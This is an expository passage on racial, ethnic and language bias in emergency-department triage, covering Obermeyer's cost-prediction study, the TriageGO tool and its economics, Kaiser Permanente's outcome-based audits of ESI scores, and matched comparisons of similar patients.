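The best-known case of a badly chosen prediction target comes from outside the emergency department. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined commercial software that selected patients for "high-risk care management," which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such software to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

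The researchers obtained the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their medical records and insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the program. For patients above the 55th percentile, the system prompted their physicians to consider the program.

Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify for the same help. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anemia.

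The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year, about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 that year and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Their costs were lower for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, including transportation, work and child care, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by clinicians. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of spending necessarily understated how ill Black patients were.

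To estimate the effect on access, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, changing only the target between them. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

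| Target | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs that the top group accounts for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model did best on its own target, but the three performed fairly similarly on the other targets. The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have had little reason to see the choice of target as a decision about race.

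Physicians corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent, and the difference is well within chance. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have produced 26.9 percent. This matters for triage tools because their makers usually point out that a nurse makes the final decision. The physicians could review each patient's record without a queue waiting, which a triage nurse rarely can.

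The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost. With the same inputs and training process, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

Predicting cost made some sense because the program existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Counting chronic illnesses instead is imperfect too, because it misses undiagnosed conditions. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the real gap was larger than the one in the study. A count of chronic illnesses would also be a poor target for triage, where an otherwise healthy 20-year-old with a ruptured spleen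 should go first.

### Why an audit against the same target finds nothing

Suppose 1,000 patients from group A and 1,000 from group B come to an emergency department with the same mix of symptoms and vital signs, and 400 in each group need a hospital bed. Physicians admit 90 percent of the group A patients who need a bed but only 70 percent of those in group B, and they admit nobody else. The records will contain 360 admissions from group A and 280 from group B.

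Now a developer trains a model on admissions, with inputs that distinguish the two groups but give no further clue about who needs a bed. A calibrated prediction is the rate of need multiplied by the chance that physicians admit a patient in need:

group A: 0.40 × 0.90 = 36 percent

group B: 0.40 × 0.70 = 28 percent.

If the department prioritizes patients with a predicted risk above 30 percent, it will prioritize everyone in group A and nobody in group B, even though the groups are equally sick.

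An auditor then checks the model's calibration against the hospital's admission records and finds a perfect match. Physicians admitted 36 percent of the patients with a score of 36 percent, and 28 percent of those with a score of 28 percent. The auditor could detect the error only by knowing how many patients needed a bed. That was 40 percent in both groups, so the scores understated need by 4 percentage points for group A and 12 for group B.

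Checking sensitivity would reveal a disparity in this example, because the cut-off flags every admitted patient in group A and none in group B. The developer could attribute this to the groups' different admission rates. A model with richer inputs that predicted every admission correctly would remove the disparity in sensitivity. Its sensitivity and precision would be 100 percent in both groups, and it would meet Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions. Yet it would give a low score to 40 of the 400 patients in group A who needed a bed, and to 120 of the 400 in group B.

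If the inputs do not distinguish the groups at all, the model predicts 32 percent for everyone, and both groups clear the cut-off. This is better for patients, but in the audit against admissions the model would now appear to exaggerate group B's risk, because physicians admitted only 28 percent of that group. Recalibrating the model within each group would remove this apparent error but return the predictions to 36 and 28 percent.

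A model can usually still distinguish groups when race is left out of its data. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) applies Obermeyer's finding to triage and lists insurance, earlier emergency visits, access to primary care and unstable housing as details that can help predict a patient's path through the health system but also encode inequity. According to AHRQ, the Kaiser Permanente team plans to check its predictor variables for bias and favor models with the least biased ones. That is sensible but would not be enough in the example, because even if the inputs were accurate for every patient, the model would still learn from them that group B's patients are less likely to need a bed.

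The figures of 90 and 70 percent are invented, but the resulting gap is not absurd. The odds ratio for Black children in the national data (0.72) would lower a 36 percent chance of admission to about 29 percent. The ratio for Black adults (0.90) would lower it to about 34 percent, still above the cut-off. Both calculations assume that the whole adjusted gap comes from unequal treatment of equally sick patients, which nobody has shown.

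To solve this, the auditor needs evidence that does not depend on the decision to admit, such as the laboratory results that Obermeyer and colleagues had. Better measurement of admissions would not help, because the admission records are already accurate. Research on admission models often lacks such independent evidence. *Machine learning to predict hospital admission at triage in paediatric emergency care*, a meta-analysis, included only studies that used the physician's decision to admit or discharge as the reference standard, so a model scores well by agreeing with physicians.

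### How TriageGO turns three predictions into a level

The Johns Hopkins triage tool mentioned earlier is called TriageGO. The emergency departments of Yale New Haven Health have had it since 2021, according to Radiometer's *Study finds that new AI-enabled tool, TriageGO, is associated with improved triage* (2025); Radiometer is the company that now markets it. The tool neither predicts cost nor copies nurses' scores. As Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, its three targets are:

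- critical care, meaning death in the hospital or admission to intensive care
- emergency surgery, meaning an operation in an operating-room suite within 12 hours of the patient's leaving the emergency department's care
- hospital admission

The tool uses the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery reaches a set threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation based on the inputs that contributed most, and can choose a different level.

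Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tool puts Ruth's risk of critical care at 2 percent, her risk of emergency surgery at 0.5 percent, and her chance of admission at 20 percent. The first two are below their thresholds, so her chance of admission might put her at level 3. If she is having a heart attack, a cardiologist will probably open the blocked artery in a catheterization laboratory, which would not normally count as surgery in an operating-room suite. Past patients like her would then be recorded in the training data as critical cases only if they died or went to intensive care. Many do go to intensive care, but a patient who did well because of fast treatment could be recorded as an ordinary admission. A nurse who suspects a heart attack should overrule the tool.

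The design is safer than ranking everyone by their chance of admission, because it keeps admission decisions away from the top two levels, where a mistake is most dangerous. But most patients are at levels 3 to 5, where physicians' past decisions have their full effect. Group B's patients from the worked example would tend to move from level 3 to level 4. They would not necessarily wait longer, because fast-track patients often get through quickly, while those in the middle wait longest. A sick patient at level 4 might see a clinician sooner than at level 3, but would be treated in an area set up for minor problems such as sprains and sore throats.

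Jeremiah Hinson, an emergency physician and one of the developers, said in an interview with Brooks (2024), in *Triage*, that a model trained on biased decisions will make similarly biased ones, and that the team left out race and ethnicity for this reason. Hinson also warned that gaps in one group's list of medical problems could make predictions less accurate for that group. The team therefore checks whether predictions are equally accurate across groups, and found that they were in its own hospitals. This check can detect the effect of missing data, but if accuracy means agreement with the recorded outcomes, as it normally does, it will not detect unequal admission of equally sick patients.

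### Why a hospital buys the tool

Levin and colleagues' study is mainly about money. It compares 170,723 visits to three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system in the 180 days before and after each one adopted TriageGO. Afterwards, nurses assigned 35.4 percent of patients to level 4 or 5, up from 23.9 percent. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, visits rose by 9.6 percent, and revenue rose from $138.3 million to $153.7 million.

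How much of that the hospitals kept depends on how one counts costs, and the study uses two methods. The "hospital management" method treats 70 percent of costs as fixed, since a department must pay for its rooms and standing staff however many patients come. Another 20 percent, for supplies and drugs, rises with the number of visits, and 10 percent, for overtime and contract labor, rises with the hours of care. By this method, costs rose by $2.9 million and the operating margin (revenue minus costs) grew by $12.6 million. The "public policy" method assumes a constant average cost per visit, which puts the increase in costs at $14.5 million and the increase in margin at $0.9 million.

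The second estimate looks too low even using the study's own figures. At the baseline of $1,600 a visit, the 7,795 additional visits would have cost about $12.5 million, leaving a gain of about $3 million. The published figure instead assumes that costs stay at the same share of revenue. Even after this correction, the two methods give very different estimates.

The researchers then calculated the break-even price per visit for a tool that made a department 5 percent more efficient. In a department with more demand than it can handle, that price was $66.02 by the hospital method and $4.69 by the policy method. If faster care brought in no additional patients, it was $8.00 by the hospital method, from savings on overtime and contract labor, and zero by the policy method. For a manager planning next year's budget, the hospital method is probably more accurate. Over a longer period, a department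 that keeps taking more patients will need more nurses and space, so its fixed costs will rise.

It is less certain that the tool caused the growth. The researchers attribute about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to TriageGO, after adjusting for other factors, and acknowledge that unmeasured differences would also affect the financial results. The three departments adopted the tool between May 2021 and April 2023, when emergency visits nationwide were recovering from the pandemic, so some of the additional patients might have come anyway.

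The study has close ties to the product's owner and was funded by Danaher, the parent company of Beckman Coulter and Radiometer. Levin and Hinson work for a Danaher subsidiary and are entitled to royalties from the technology, as is Johns Hopkins University. Levin also co-founded StoCastic, the start-up that sold TriageGO to Beckman Coulter, and Hinson was its chief medical officer, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022). Two other authors worked for Danaher subsidiaries, and two more have research funding from Beckman Coulter. The remaining two of the eight report no conflict of interest. These ties matter because the team chose the study's assumptions, though anyone can change them using the published spreadsheet and code.

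TriageGO predicts intensive care, surgery and admission. Revenue is not one of its targets, and insurance is not among its inputs. A hospital may buy the tool to increase revenue, but that doesn't mean the tool ranks patients by how profitable they are. The care-management software, by contrast, had a flawed target, so it would have underestimated Black patients' needs even in a hospital with no interest in saving money.

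The buyer's motive can still affect patients through the choice of thresholds. Someone has to decide what chance of admission separates level 3 from level 4, and a department that earns more by treating more people has a reason to set that threshold high. Levin told Johns Hopkins Medicine that the tool helps nurses "confidently identify a larger group of those low risk patients," who then leave sooner. If the patients really are low-risk, everyone benefits. An auditor should ask who chose the thresholds and check what happened to the patients moved to less urgent levels.

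Levin and colleagues reply that efficiency benefits patients as well as budgets, since earlier research links shorter stays to less illness and greater satisfaction. This is plausible, because a man with a minor complaint who goes to the fast track leaves a bed in the main department free for Ruth. A slightly less accurate ranking that moves everyone through faster could even help urgent patients more than a perfect ranking in a department where patients are stuck waiting.

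But those patients benefit only if the freed time reaches them. In the scenario behind the $66.02 figure, the researchers assume that additional visits take up all of it, so the total hours of care stay the same. Something similar seems to have happened at Yale New Haven. Multiplying visits by the median stay gives a rough total about 3 percent higher after the departments adopted the tool, so they were probably no emptier than before. The additional patients benefited by getting care that they might otherwise have had to seek elsewhere. The economic study did not model effects on patients, so it leaves open the clinical question of whether the most urgent ones reached a bed sooner.

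Triage errors can also harm one group more than another even when the average stay gets shorter. A department could shorten the typical stay by 16 minutes and still send a larger share of group B's seriously ill patients than of group A's to the fast track, because physicians had admitted fewer patients like them in the past.

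## Checking triage scores against what happened to patients

Hospitals rarely get a second opinion on a triage score, but they do record what happens to the patient afterward. An outcome-based audit compares each assigned level with the care or harm that followed and counts the mismatches in each patient group. Sax and colleagues conducted what they believe is the largest such audit, covering 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California from 2016 to 2020. They found more undertriage and more overtriage in Black patients' visits than in white patients' visits. The interpretation of these differences depends heavily on what the study counted as an error.

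### How the researchers defined an error

In most earlier studies, experts reread charts or judged written cases, which is too slow for millions of visits. Sax's team of five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses instead wrote rules that a computer could apply to the electronic record. They sorted treatments and events into four classes through structured group discussion.

The most critical event of the stay determines the patient's class. Class 1 covers life-saving care within an hour of arrival, such as a breathing tube, a transfusion, or admission to intensive care, an operating room or a catheterization laboratory. It also includes death in the emergency department. Class 2 includes most of the same events when they happen after the first hour, a second list of critical drugs, and some other urgent treatments. Classes 3 and 4 are less critical. The computer also counts the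 types of resource used, as a nurse does at question C, but it leaves out specialist consultations and simple procedures such as stitches because the records did not list them consistently.

| Level the nurse assigned | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | Fewer than two types of resource and no class 1 or 2 event |
| 2 | A class 1 event | Fewer than two types of resource |
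| 3 | A class 1 or 2 event | Fewer than two types of resource |
| 4 | An event of any class, hospital admission, or more than one type of resource | No resources |
| 5 | An event of any class, hospital admission, or any resource | Not possible |

Suppose Ruth's blood tests and ECG are normal and she goes home. She used two types of resource and had no critical event, so level 2 and level 3 both count as correct, and the audit doesn't show that her two nurses disagreed.

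Suppose she is having a heart attack and reaches the catheterization laboratory 50 minutes after arriving. That is a class 1 event, so under these rules even a nurse who put her at level 2, as the handbook advises, has undertriaged her. If she had reached the laboratory after 70 minutes, the same score would have been correct. A hospital that treats heart attacks faster will therefore seem to have worse triage. In their later study of three dangerous diagnoses, Sax and colleagues counted 2,175 patients as undertriaged, but only 1,236 had a level less urgent than 2, so at least 939 were counted as undertriaged despite being at level 2.

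To check the rules, the eight clinicians first reviewed more than 400 charts, adjusting the definitions as they went. Pairs of them then reviewed 200 randomly chosen charts without seeing the computer's results, and their judgments matched those results 96 percent of the time. Most disagreements involved things that are poorly recorded in charts, such as pain or a patient's social problems. Because the reviewers had written the rules themselves, their agreement shows that the computer applied their definitions faithfully, but not whether other clinicians would accept those definitions.

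The overtriage label was much less reliable in the study of three diagnoses. Two physicians reread 50 charts and agreed with more than 95 percent of the "undertriaged" and "correct" labels but fewer than half of the "overtriaged" ones. Many of the disputed patients had been correctly assigned level 1 but left the department for definitive care before staff there had given any critical treatment. Only 118 patients in that study were labeled overtriaged, and most of the 1.5 million visits labeled overtriaged in the main audit probably involved much milder complaints, so the result can't be applied to them.

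### What the nurse could have known

The rules compare each score with the level a nurse would have chosen if the patient's exact needs had been known on arrival. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the nurse made a mistake.

*Under-triage* (Berkowitz, Morrison and colleagues, 2022) reports on 1,423 children at a children's hospital in Washington, D.C., whom nurses had put at level 4 or 5 and physicians had then admitted. Pairs of nurses and physicians reviewed 267 of these charts and found that the information available at triage should have led to another level in only 127 cases, or 48 percent. In 18 percent, the physician had learned something that the reviewers did not expect a triage nurse to find out. In 13 percent, the admission was at the physician's discretion, and in another 13 percent the child's illness had progressed after triage.

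By far the most common real error was failing to put together information the nurse had or should have obtained, including grossly abnormal vital signs. The 48 percent figure comes from one hospital and relies on a simple definition based on admission. Sax's rules might do better because they use specific treatments and their timing, but Sax and colleagues concede that the rules cannot fully account for patients who deteriorate unexpectedly.

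Deterioration can also bias comparisons between groups. If two patients arrive equally ill and both correctly get level 3, the one who waits longer has more time to get worse. When one group waits longer for reasons unrelated to its scores, such as going to busier hospitals, more of its correct scores will look like undertriage.

### How often triage missed critical illness

By these rules, nurses undertriaged 3.3 percent of visits and overtriaged 28.9 percent. A Kaiser Permanente press release, *Widely used triage method overestimates severity*, gives an overtriage rate of about 25 percent, but the figure is 28.9 percent in both the article's current text and the abstract under its original title, *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (2023). The journal has evidently revised the article since March 2023, because the title now specifies version 4 of the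 scale and one reference lists an access date in May 2024. The journal appears not to have published a correction notice.

Undertriage is rare partly because critical illness is rare. Of the patients who had a class 1 or 2 event, nurses had put 65.9 percent at level 1 or 2 and the remaining third or so at lower levels. Of the other patients, they had put 83.4 percent at levels 3 to 5. Together with the number of patients at each level, these rates imply that about 3 percent of visits involved a critical event, and that only about one in nine patients at levels 1 and 2 had one. This low precision is not necessarily a fault, since chest pain that might come from the heart, for example, belongs at level 2 even if tests later rule out a heart attack.

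The article reports that 60.9 percent of patients with a class 1 event were undertriaged. Most of them were at level 2, where staff should still have found them a bed quickly. The 14.1 percent at levels 3 to 5, who made up 4,014 visits over five years, are a bigger concern. Nurses rated some stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs at level 4, and some patients with septic shock at level 3.

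The researchers classed a third of all undertriage, 57,794 visits, as "meaningful," mainly because a patient at level 3 or 4 had a class 1 or 2 event. Much of the rest involved patients who needed one more type of test than the nurse had predicted. Undertriaged level-3 patients received concentrated dextrose, a treatment for low blood sugar, more often than any other critical drug. These 11,984 visits made up about a fifth of the meaningful undertriage, and more than half of the patients were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. Some of them may have arrived with normal blood sugar and then waited too long without food. Sax and colleagues suggest that assigning these patients to level 2 could have led to earlier blood-sugar checks and meals, and that flagging these drugs in the record would help the nurse.

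### Why one group can have more of both errors

The table shows the share of all visits with each error, calculated from the article's counts, and the researchers' adjusted relative risks. These risks are adjusted for hospital, vital signs, age, other illnesses, means of arrival and several other factors. Each compares a group with the reference group, which is marked 1.

| Patients | Undertriaged visits | Overtriaged visits | Adjusted risk of undertriage | Adjusted risk of overtriage |
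|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 26.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 4.0% | 34.6% | 1.18 | 1.05 |
| Hispanic | 3.3% | 31.0% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Asian | 3.1% | 27.8% | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Men | 3.7% | 29.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Women | 3.0% | 28.3% | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Aged 18–29 | 3.3% | 41.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Aged 80 or over | 3.0% | 16.6% | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The difference was larger when race and sex were considered together, with Black men having a 41 percent higher adjusted risk of undertriage than white women. Risk rose only slightly with neighborhood poverty, by 3 percent for undertriage and 1 percent for overtriage per standard deviation of additional deprivation. The article's discussion section lists Hispanic patients among those with higher error rates, but after adjustment their risks were almost the same as white patients'.

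The adjusted figures are easy to misread because they leave out overtriaged visits and compare undertriaged visits only with correctly scored ones. Patients aged 80 or over have a 34 percent lower "risk" of undertriage than young adults, yet the undertriaged share of all visits is nearly the same, at 3.0 percent for the oldest patients and 3.3 percent for young adults. The difference in risk is large because 41 percent of young adults' visits were overtriaged. Without overtriaged visits, the undertriaged share is 3.6 percent for the oldest patients and 5.6 percent for young adults.

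The pattern is the same for race. Across all visits, Black patients were undertriaged at 1.28 times the rate of white patients. Excluding overtriaged visits raised the ratio to 1.45, and adjustment then reduced it to 1.18. Adjustment removed a larger share of the overtriage gap, reducing that ratio from about 1.34 to 1.05.

An auditor should adjust for the hospital to find out whether nurses in the same department scored patients differently, but the adjustment can hide disadvantages that come from differences between departments. Undertriage rates varied by a factor of three across the 21 departments, and overtriage rates by a factor of two and a half. If Black patients more often went to departments with high error rates, adjusting for the hospital would hide the disadvantage they experienced.

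Nurses can undertriage and overtriage the same group more often when they find it harder to tell which of its members are sick. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of them urgent. In the first group, nurses recognize 80 of the urgent patients and wrongly flag 90 of the others. In the second, where medical histories are often missing, they recognize 70 and wrongly flag 180. Undertriage is then 2 percent of visits in the first group and 3 percent in the second, while overtriage is 9 percent in the first and 18 percent in the second. If nurses simply took Black patients' complaints less seriously, we would instead expect more undertriage but less overtriage.

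The data offer some support for this explanation. Patients outside the Kaiser Permanente health plan, whose records therefore contained less information, had a 15 percent higher adjusted risk of undertriage and a 10 percent higher risk of overtriage. But opposite biases could also produce the same totals, if nurses underestimated Black patients' urgency for one complaint and overestimated it for another. Differences in why patients came could produce them too, because a group with more minor complaints has more patients whom nurses can overtriage.

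### Why these rates are not sensitivity

The undertriage rate is the number of urgent patients missed divided by all visits, including those by patients who were never in danger. It therefore rises with the number of urgent patients as well as with the share of them that nurses miss. In the earlier example, groups A and B each had 1,000 patients, of whom 200 in group A and 100 in group B were urgent. If nurses find 80 percent of the urgent patients in both groups, they miss 40 in group A and 20 in group B, so the undertriage rates are 4 and 2 percent even though sensitivity is equal. If nurses instead miss 40 patients in each group, both rates are 4 percent, but sensitivity is 80 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B.

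Sax and colleagues report sensitivity for all patients combined, not by race or sex. The rates of 4.0 and 3.1 percent could mean that nurses were more likely to miss critical illness in Black patients than in white patients, that a larger share of Black patients were critically ill, or both. The adjustment for vital signs and other illnesses makes the second explanation less likely to account for the whole gap, but it can't substitute for calculating sensitivity in each group. Counts of critical events by group and triage level, which the team must have had, would settle the question.

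### If the care itself was unequal

The definitions of error depend on the care patients received, so they have the same weakness as any target based on treatment. In this audit, however, the direction of the distortion is predictable.

Undertreating a group of patients raises its measured overtriage and lowers its measured undertriage. Suppose physicians order fewer tests and treatments for Black patients than for equally sick white patients. Some Black patients whom a nurse correctly put at level 3 will then use only one type of resource and count as overtriaged. Others, whom a nurse put at level 3 when they needed a more urgent level, will not get the critical drug that would have exposed the mistake, so they will count as correctly triaged.

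Undertreatment could help explain why 34.6 percent of Black patients' visits were overtriaged, but not why 4.0 percent were undertriaged. If undertreatment was common, the real gap in undertriage was probably larger than the measured one. The gap in undertriage is therefore more convincing evidence of a problem than the much larger gap in overtriage.

*Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine* (Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain, 2025) reports a contrary result from a children's trauma center. It counted a child as undertriaged if a nurse assigned level 4 or 5 and the child was then admitted or received oxygen, intravenous drugs or nebulized drugs. White children had 2.1 times the adjusted odds of undertriage that Black children had. Nurses there may have underestimated how sick white children were more often, but a gap in the same direction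 could also arise if physicians treated or admitted white children more readily. The national difference in admission mentioned earlier, 28 percent lower odds for Black children, would by itself give a ratio of about 1.4, so other treatments would also have to differ to explain the full gap this way.

### The same method applied to children

Sax's team adapted its rules for 1,016,816 visits by children to the same 21 departments in the same years. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) reports that nurses scored only 34.1 percent of these visits correctly, overtriaged 58.5 percent, and undertriaged 7.4 percent.

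The computer can record an error where the nurse was right, so its figure of two children in three is not a reliable measure of how often triage nurses are wrong. A child with a cut hand, for example, may need an X-ray and stitches. The ESI counts these as two types of resource, which makes the child level 3, but the computer counts only the X-ray and records overtriage. An editorial published with the study made this criticism and added that the researchers had left out pain, according to MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage?*. In *Are ESI Levels Accurate for Triage of Pediatric Patients?* (2025), The Skeptics' Guide to Emergency Medicine, a podcast that reviews research, accepts that ESI levels are often inaccurate for children but doubts the reported rate. The hosts also ask whether it matters that a child at level 4 turned out to need no resources, which seems a fair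 question about many of the overtriaged visits.

The undertriage figure also varies between analyses. Kaiser Permanente's *Current emergency room methods often overtriage children* describes a later analysis of more than a million children's visits to the same departments in the same period. That analysis found the same overtriage rate, 58.5 percent, but an undertriage rate of 4.3 percent, most likely because it defined undertriage more narrowly. For adults, Sax and colleagues note that earlier estimates of all triage errors ranged from 12 to 45 percent, depending on the definition.

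The racial pattern among children also differed from the one among adults. Compared with white children, the adjusted risk of undertriage was 10 percent higher for Asian children, 5 percent higher for Black children and 4 percent higher for Hispanic children. Among adults, Asian and white patients had about the same risk, and only Black patients had a clearly higher one. A modest change to the definitions might reverse differences as small as 4 or 5 percent.

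### Children in a mental-health crisis

*Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) develops different rules for behavioral-health visits, such as those for depression, self-injury or aggression. The study covered children aged 5 to 17 at 15 emergency departments, mostly in children's hospitals, from 2021 to 2023. Its rules use the first vital signs, pain score and level of consciousness as well as the care that followed. This is an improvement, because a heart rate on arrival doesn't depend on what a physician later chose to order. The researchers also searched clinicians' notes for consultations and procedures, which Sax's team had been unable to count.

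Of the 74,564 visits with enough data, 57.1 percent counted as overtriaged and 8.5 percent as undertriaged. The overtriage figure is probably too high, because the dataset did not record whether children were a danger to themselves or others. The handbook assigns level 2 to children who pose such a danger, and nurses had assigned that level to 83.5 percent of all the behavioral-health visits. If a nurse correctly put a suicidal 15-year-old with normal vital signs and little pain at level 2, the visit would usually count as overtriaged.

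The clearest difference was by language. Nurses undertriaged 10.4 percent of visits by children recorded as preferring Spanish, compared with 8.3 percent for English. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 31 percent higher for the Spanish-preference group (95 percent confidence interval, 11 to 54 percent). Overtriage was less common in that group, at 53.4 percent compared with 57.4 percent. This is the pattern one would expect if nurses systematically underestimated how urgently these children needed care.

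Part of the gap may come from how the rules handle level 3, where nurses put 13.6 percent of the Spanish-preferring children and 8.6 percent of the English-preferring ones. At that level, the rules treat a single high vital sign or a pain score of 7 as proof of undertriage, whereas the handbook only asks the nurse to consider level 2. But the higher share at level 3 could itself result from missed warnings. Nurses learn about suicidal thoughts mostly by talking with the child and family, and Hoffmann and colleagues cite research showing that emergency staff often fail to use professional interpreters.

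Other evidence on language is mixed. At the children's trauma center, the odds of undertriage were 60 percent higher when families preferred Spanish. In Sax's audit of adults, patients whose main language was not English had slightly lower adjusted risks of both undertriage and overtriage. Triage of mental-health complaints may depend more on conversation than triage of most adult emergencies, but the hospitals may also differ in how they provide interpreters.

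Before adjustment, nurses undertriaged white children slightly more often (8.5 percent of visits) than Black children (8.3 percent) or Hispanic children (8.1 percent). After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 28 percent higher for Black children and 46 percent higher for Hispanic children than for white children. The model compares children within the same hospital, so one possible explanation is that Black and Hispanic children more often went to hospitals with little undertriage, but were undertriaged more often than white children within each hospital. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that biased use of tests and treatments could distort their measure.

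This newer study's definitions follow the handbook for version 5 of the ESI, but most of the visits took place before the handbook's release. Like Sax's audits, the study can't show whether the new guidance on bias narrowed the gaps.

### Did the errors harm patients?

Auditing scores would matter less if emergency staff quickly corrected the mistakes. In *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) returned to almost exactly the same 5.3 million adult visits to see whether patients with incorrect scores waited longer. After adjustment, undertriaged patients with critical needs waited 8 minutes longer for care than correctly scored patients with critical needs. Overtriaged patients with minor needs waited 3 minutes longer than correctly scored patients with minor needs, and stayed 42 minutes longer in total.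 Overtriage therefore seems to delay the overtriaged patients too, probably because people who could have used the fast track end up in the main department.

Kaiser Permanente reported that the study found no increase in deaths associated with undertriage. This is only partly reassuring, because nurses are most likely to recognize the patients who look closest to death. The correctly scored group therefore probably includes more people who would have died however quickly they were treated, and adjusting for vital signs and earlier illnesses removes only part of that difference. An average delay of 8 minutes can also include much longer delays for particular treatments, as in the study of three diagnoses.

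The people most likely to suffer from a long wait may also be missing from the data. The original audit by Sax and colleagues excluded patients who left without being seen or against medical advice, and the 2026 study presumably does too, since it has only 95 fewer visits. Suppose two groups each have 100 urgent patients, and nurses undertriage 20 in each group. If everyone in the first group stays, the audit finds an error rate of 20 percent. If 5 of the undertriaged patients in the second group give up and go home, it finds 15 errors among 95 patients, or 16 percent, so triage appears to have been better for the group whose patients gave up waiting.

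## Comparing the scores given to similar patients

A matched comparison looks at the triage levels that nurses gave to patients from different groups whose records looked similar at arrival. It needs no information about what happened afterward, so it can include patients who left before a physician saw them. Many outcome-based audits omit these patients, though the triage nurse has usually scored them already. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) included 5,826 visits by people who left without being seen. But a matched comparison can't show which level was right. If similar patients from two groups got different levels, nurses may have undertriaged one group, overtriaged the other, or responded correctly to something the record leaves out.

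### Finding similar patients in a record

Coggan and colleagues used a public database, MIMIC-IV-ED, to study 389,835 adult visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2011 to 2019. Nurses put 37 percent of these patients at level 1 or 2. Complaints and vital signs differ between patient groups, and analysts usually account for this in one of two ways.

Regression adjustment fits one equation to all the visits, such as

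log(odds of level 1 or 2) = a + b × Black + c × fast heart rate + d × chest pain + …

Each item equals 1 if it applies to the patient and 0 if it doesn't. A computer finds the values of a, b, c and d that best reproduce the nurses' scores. b measures the difference associated with being Black when the other items are equal, and e^b is the adjusted odds ratio. One weakness is that the equation gives an answer even when hardly anyone in one group resembles anyone in the other.

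Propensity matching, which Coggan and colleagues used, compares patients in pairs. The analyst fits an equation that uses the rest of the record to predict whether a patient is Black or white. The analyst then pairs each Black patient with a white patient who has nearly the same prediction, and discards anyone without a close match. Paired patients may have quite different symptoms, but over thousands of pairs both groups should have about the same mix of complaints, vital signs and ambulance arrivals. The analyst checks that they do.

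The odds ratio depends only on pairs in which just one patient got an urgent level. If the Black patient got it in 152 of those pairs and the white patient in 200, for example, the ratio would be 152/200, or 0.76, which is what Coggan and colleagues found. A ratio of 0.76 would lower a 37 percent chance of an urgent level to about 31 percent. The ratios for Hispanic and Asian patients, also compared with white patients, were 0.79 and 0.89.

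Patients count as "similar" here if they are alike in the information that the hospital recorded and the analyst chose to use. Coggan and colleagues put heart rates from 100 to 150 in one category, so Ruth, at 104, could count as similar to someone at 145. They did not use oxygen saturation, which can also be misleading because oximeters can read too high in patients with dark skin.

The article's list of adjustments doesn't mention age either. Joseph, Landry and colleagues (2022) reported in *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores* that the median age at the same hospital was 58 for white patients and 52 for Black patients. Coggan and colleagues found that the odds of an urgent level rose by about a sixth with each decade of middle age. If their comparison by race left age out, the six-year difference could account for perhaps a third of the gap between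 Black and white patients.

### Less urgent scores and more work for physicians

*Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) provides the most striking evidence of undertriage from this kind of study. It covers 249,829 adult visits to seven emergency departments in the Mass General Brigham network between 2019 and 2022, all for chest pain, abdominal pain, shortness of breath, nausea or vomiting, or a fall. Nurses put 27.2 percent of white patients at level 2, compared with 23.1 percent of Black patients and 18.6 percent of Hispanic patients.

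For each complaint, Hispanic patients were rated less urgent on average than white patients. Black patients were too, except for shortness of breath, where the averages were equal. Asian patients' scores clearly differed from white patients' only for falls.

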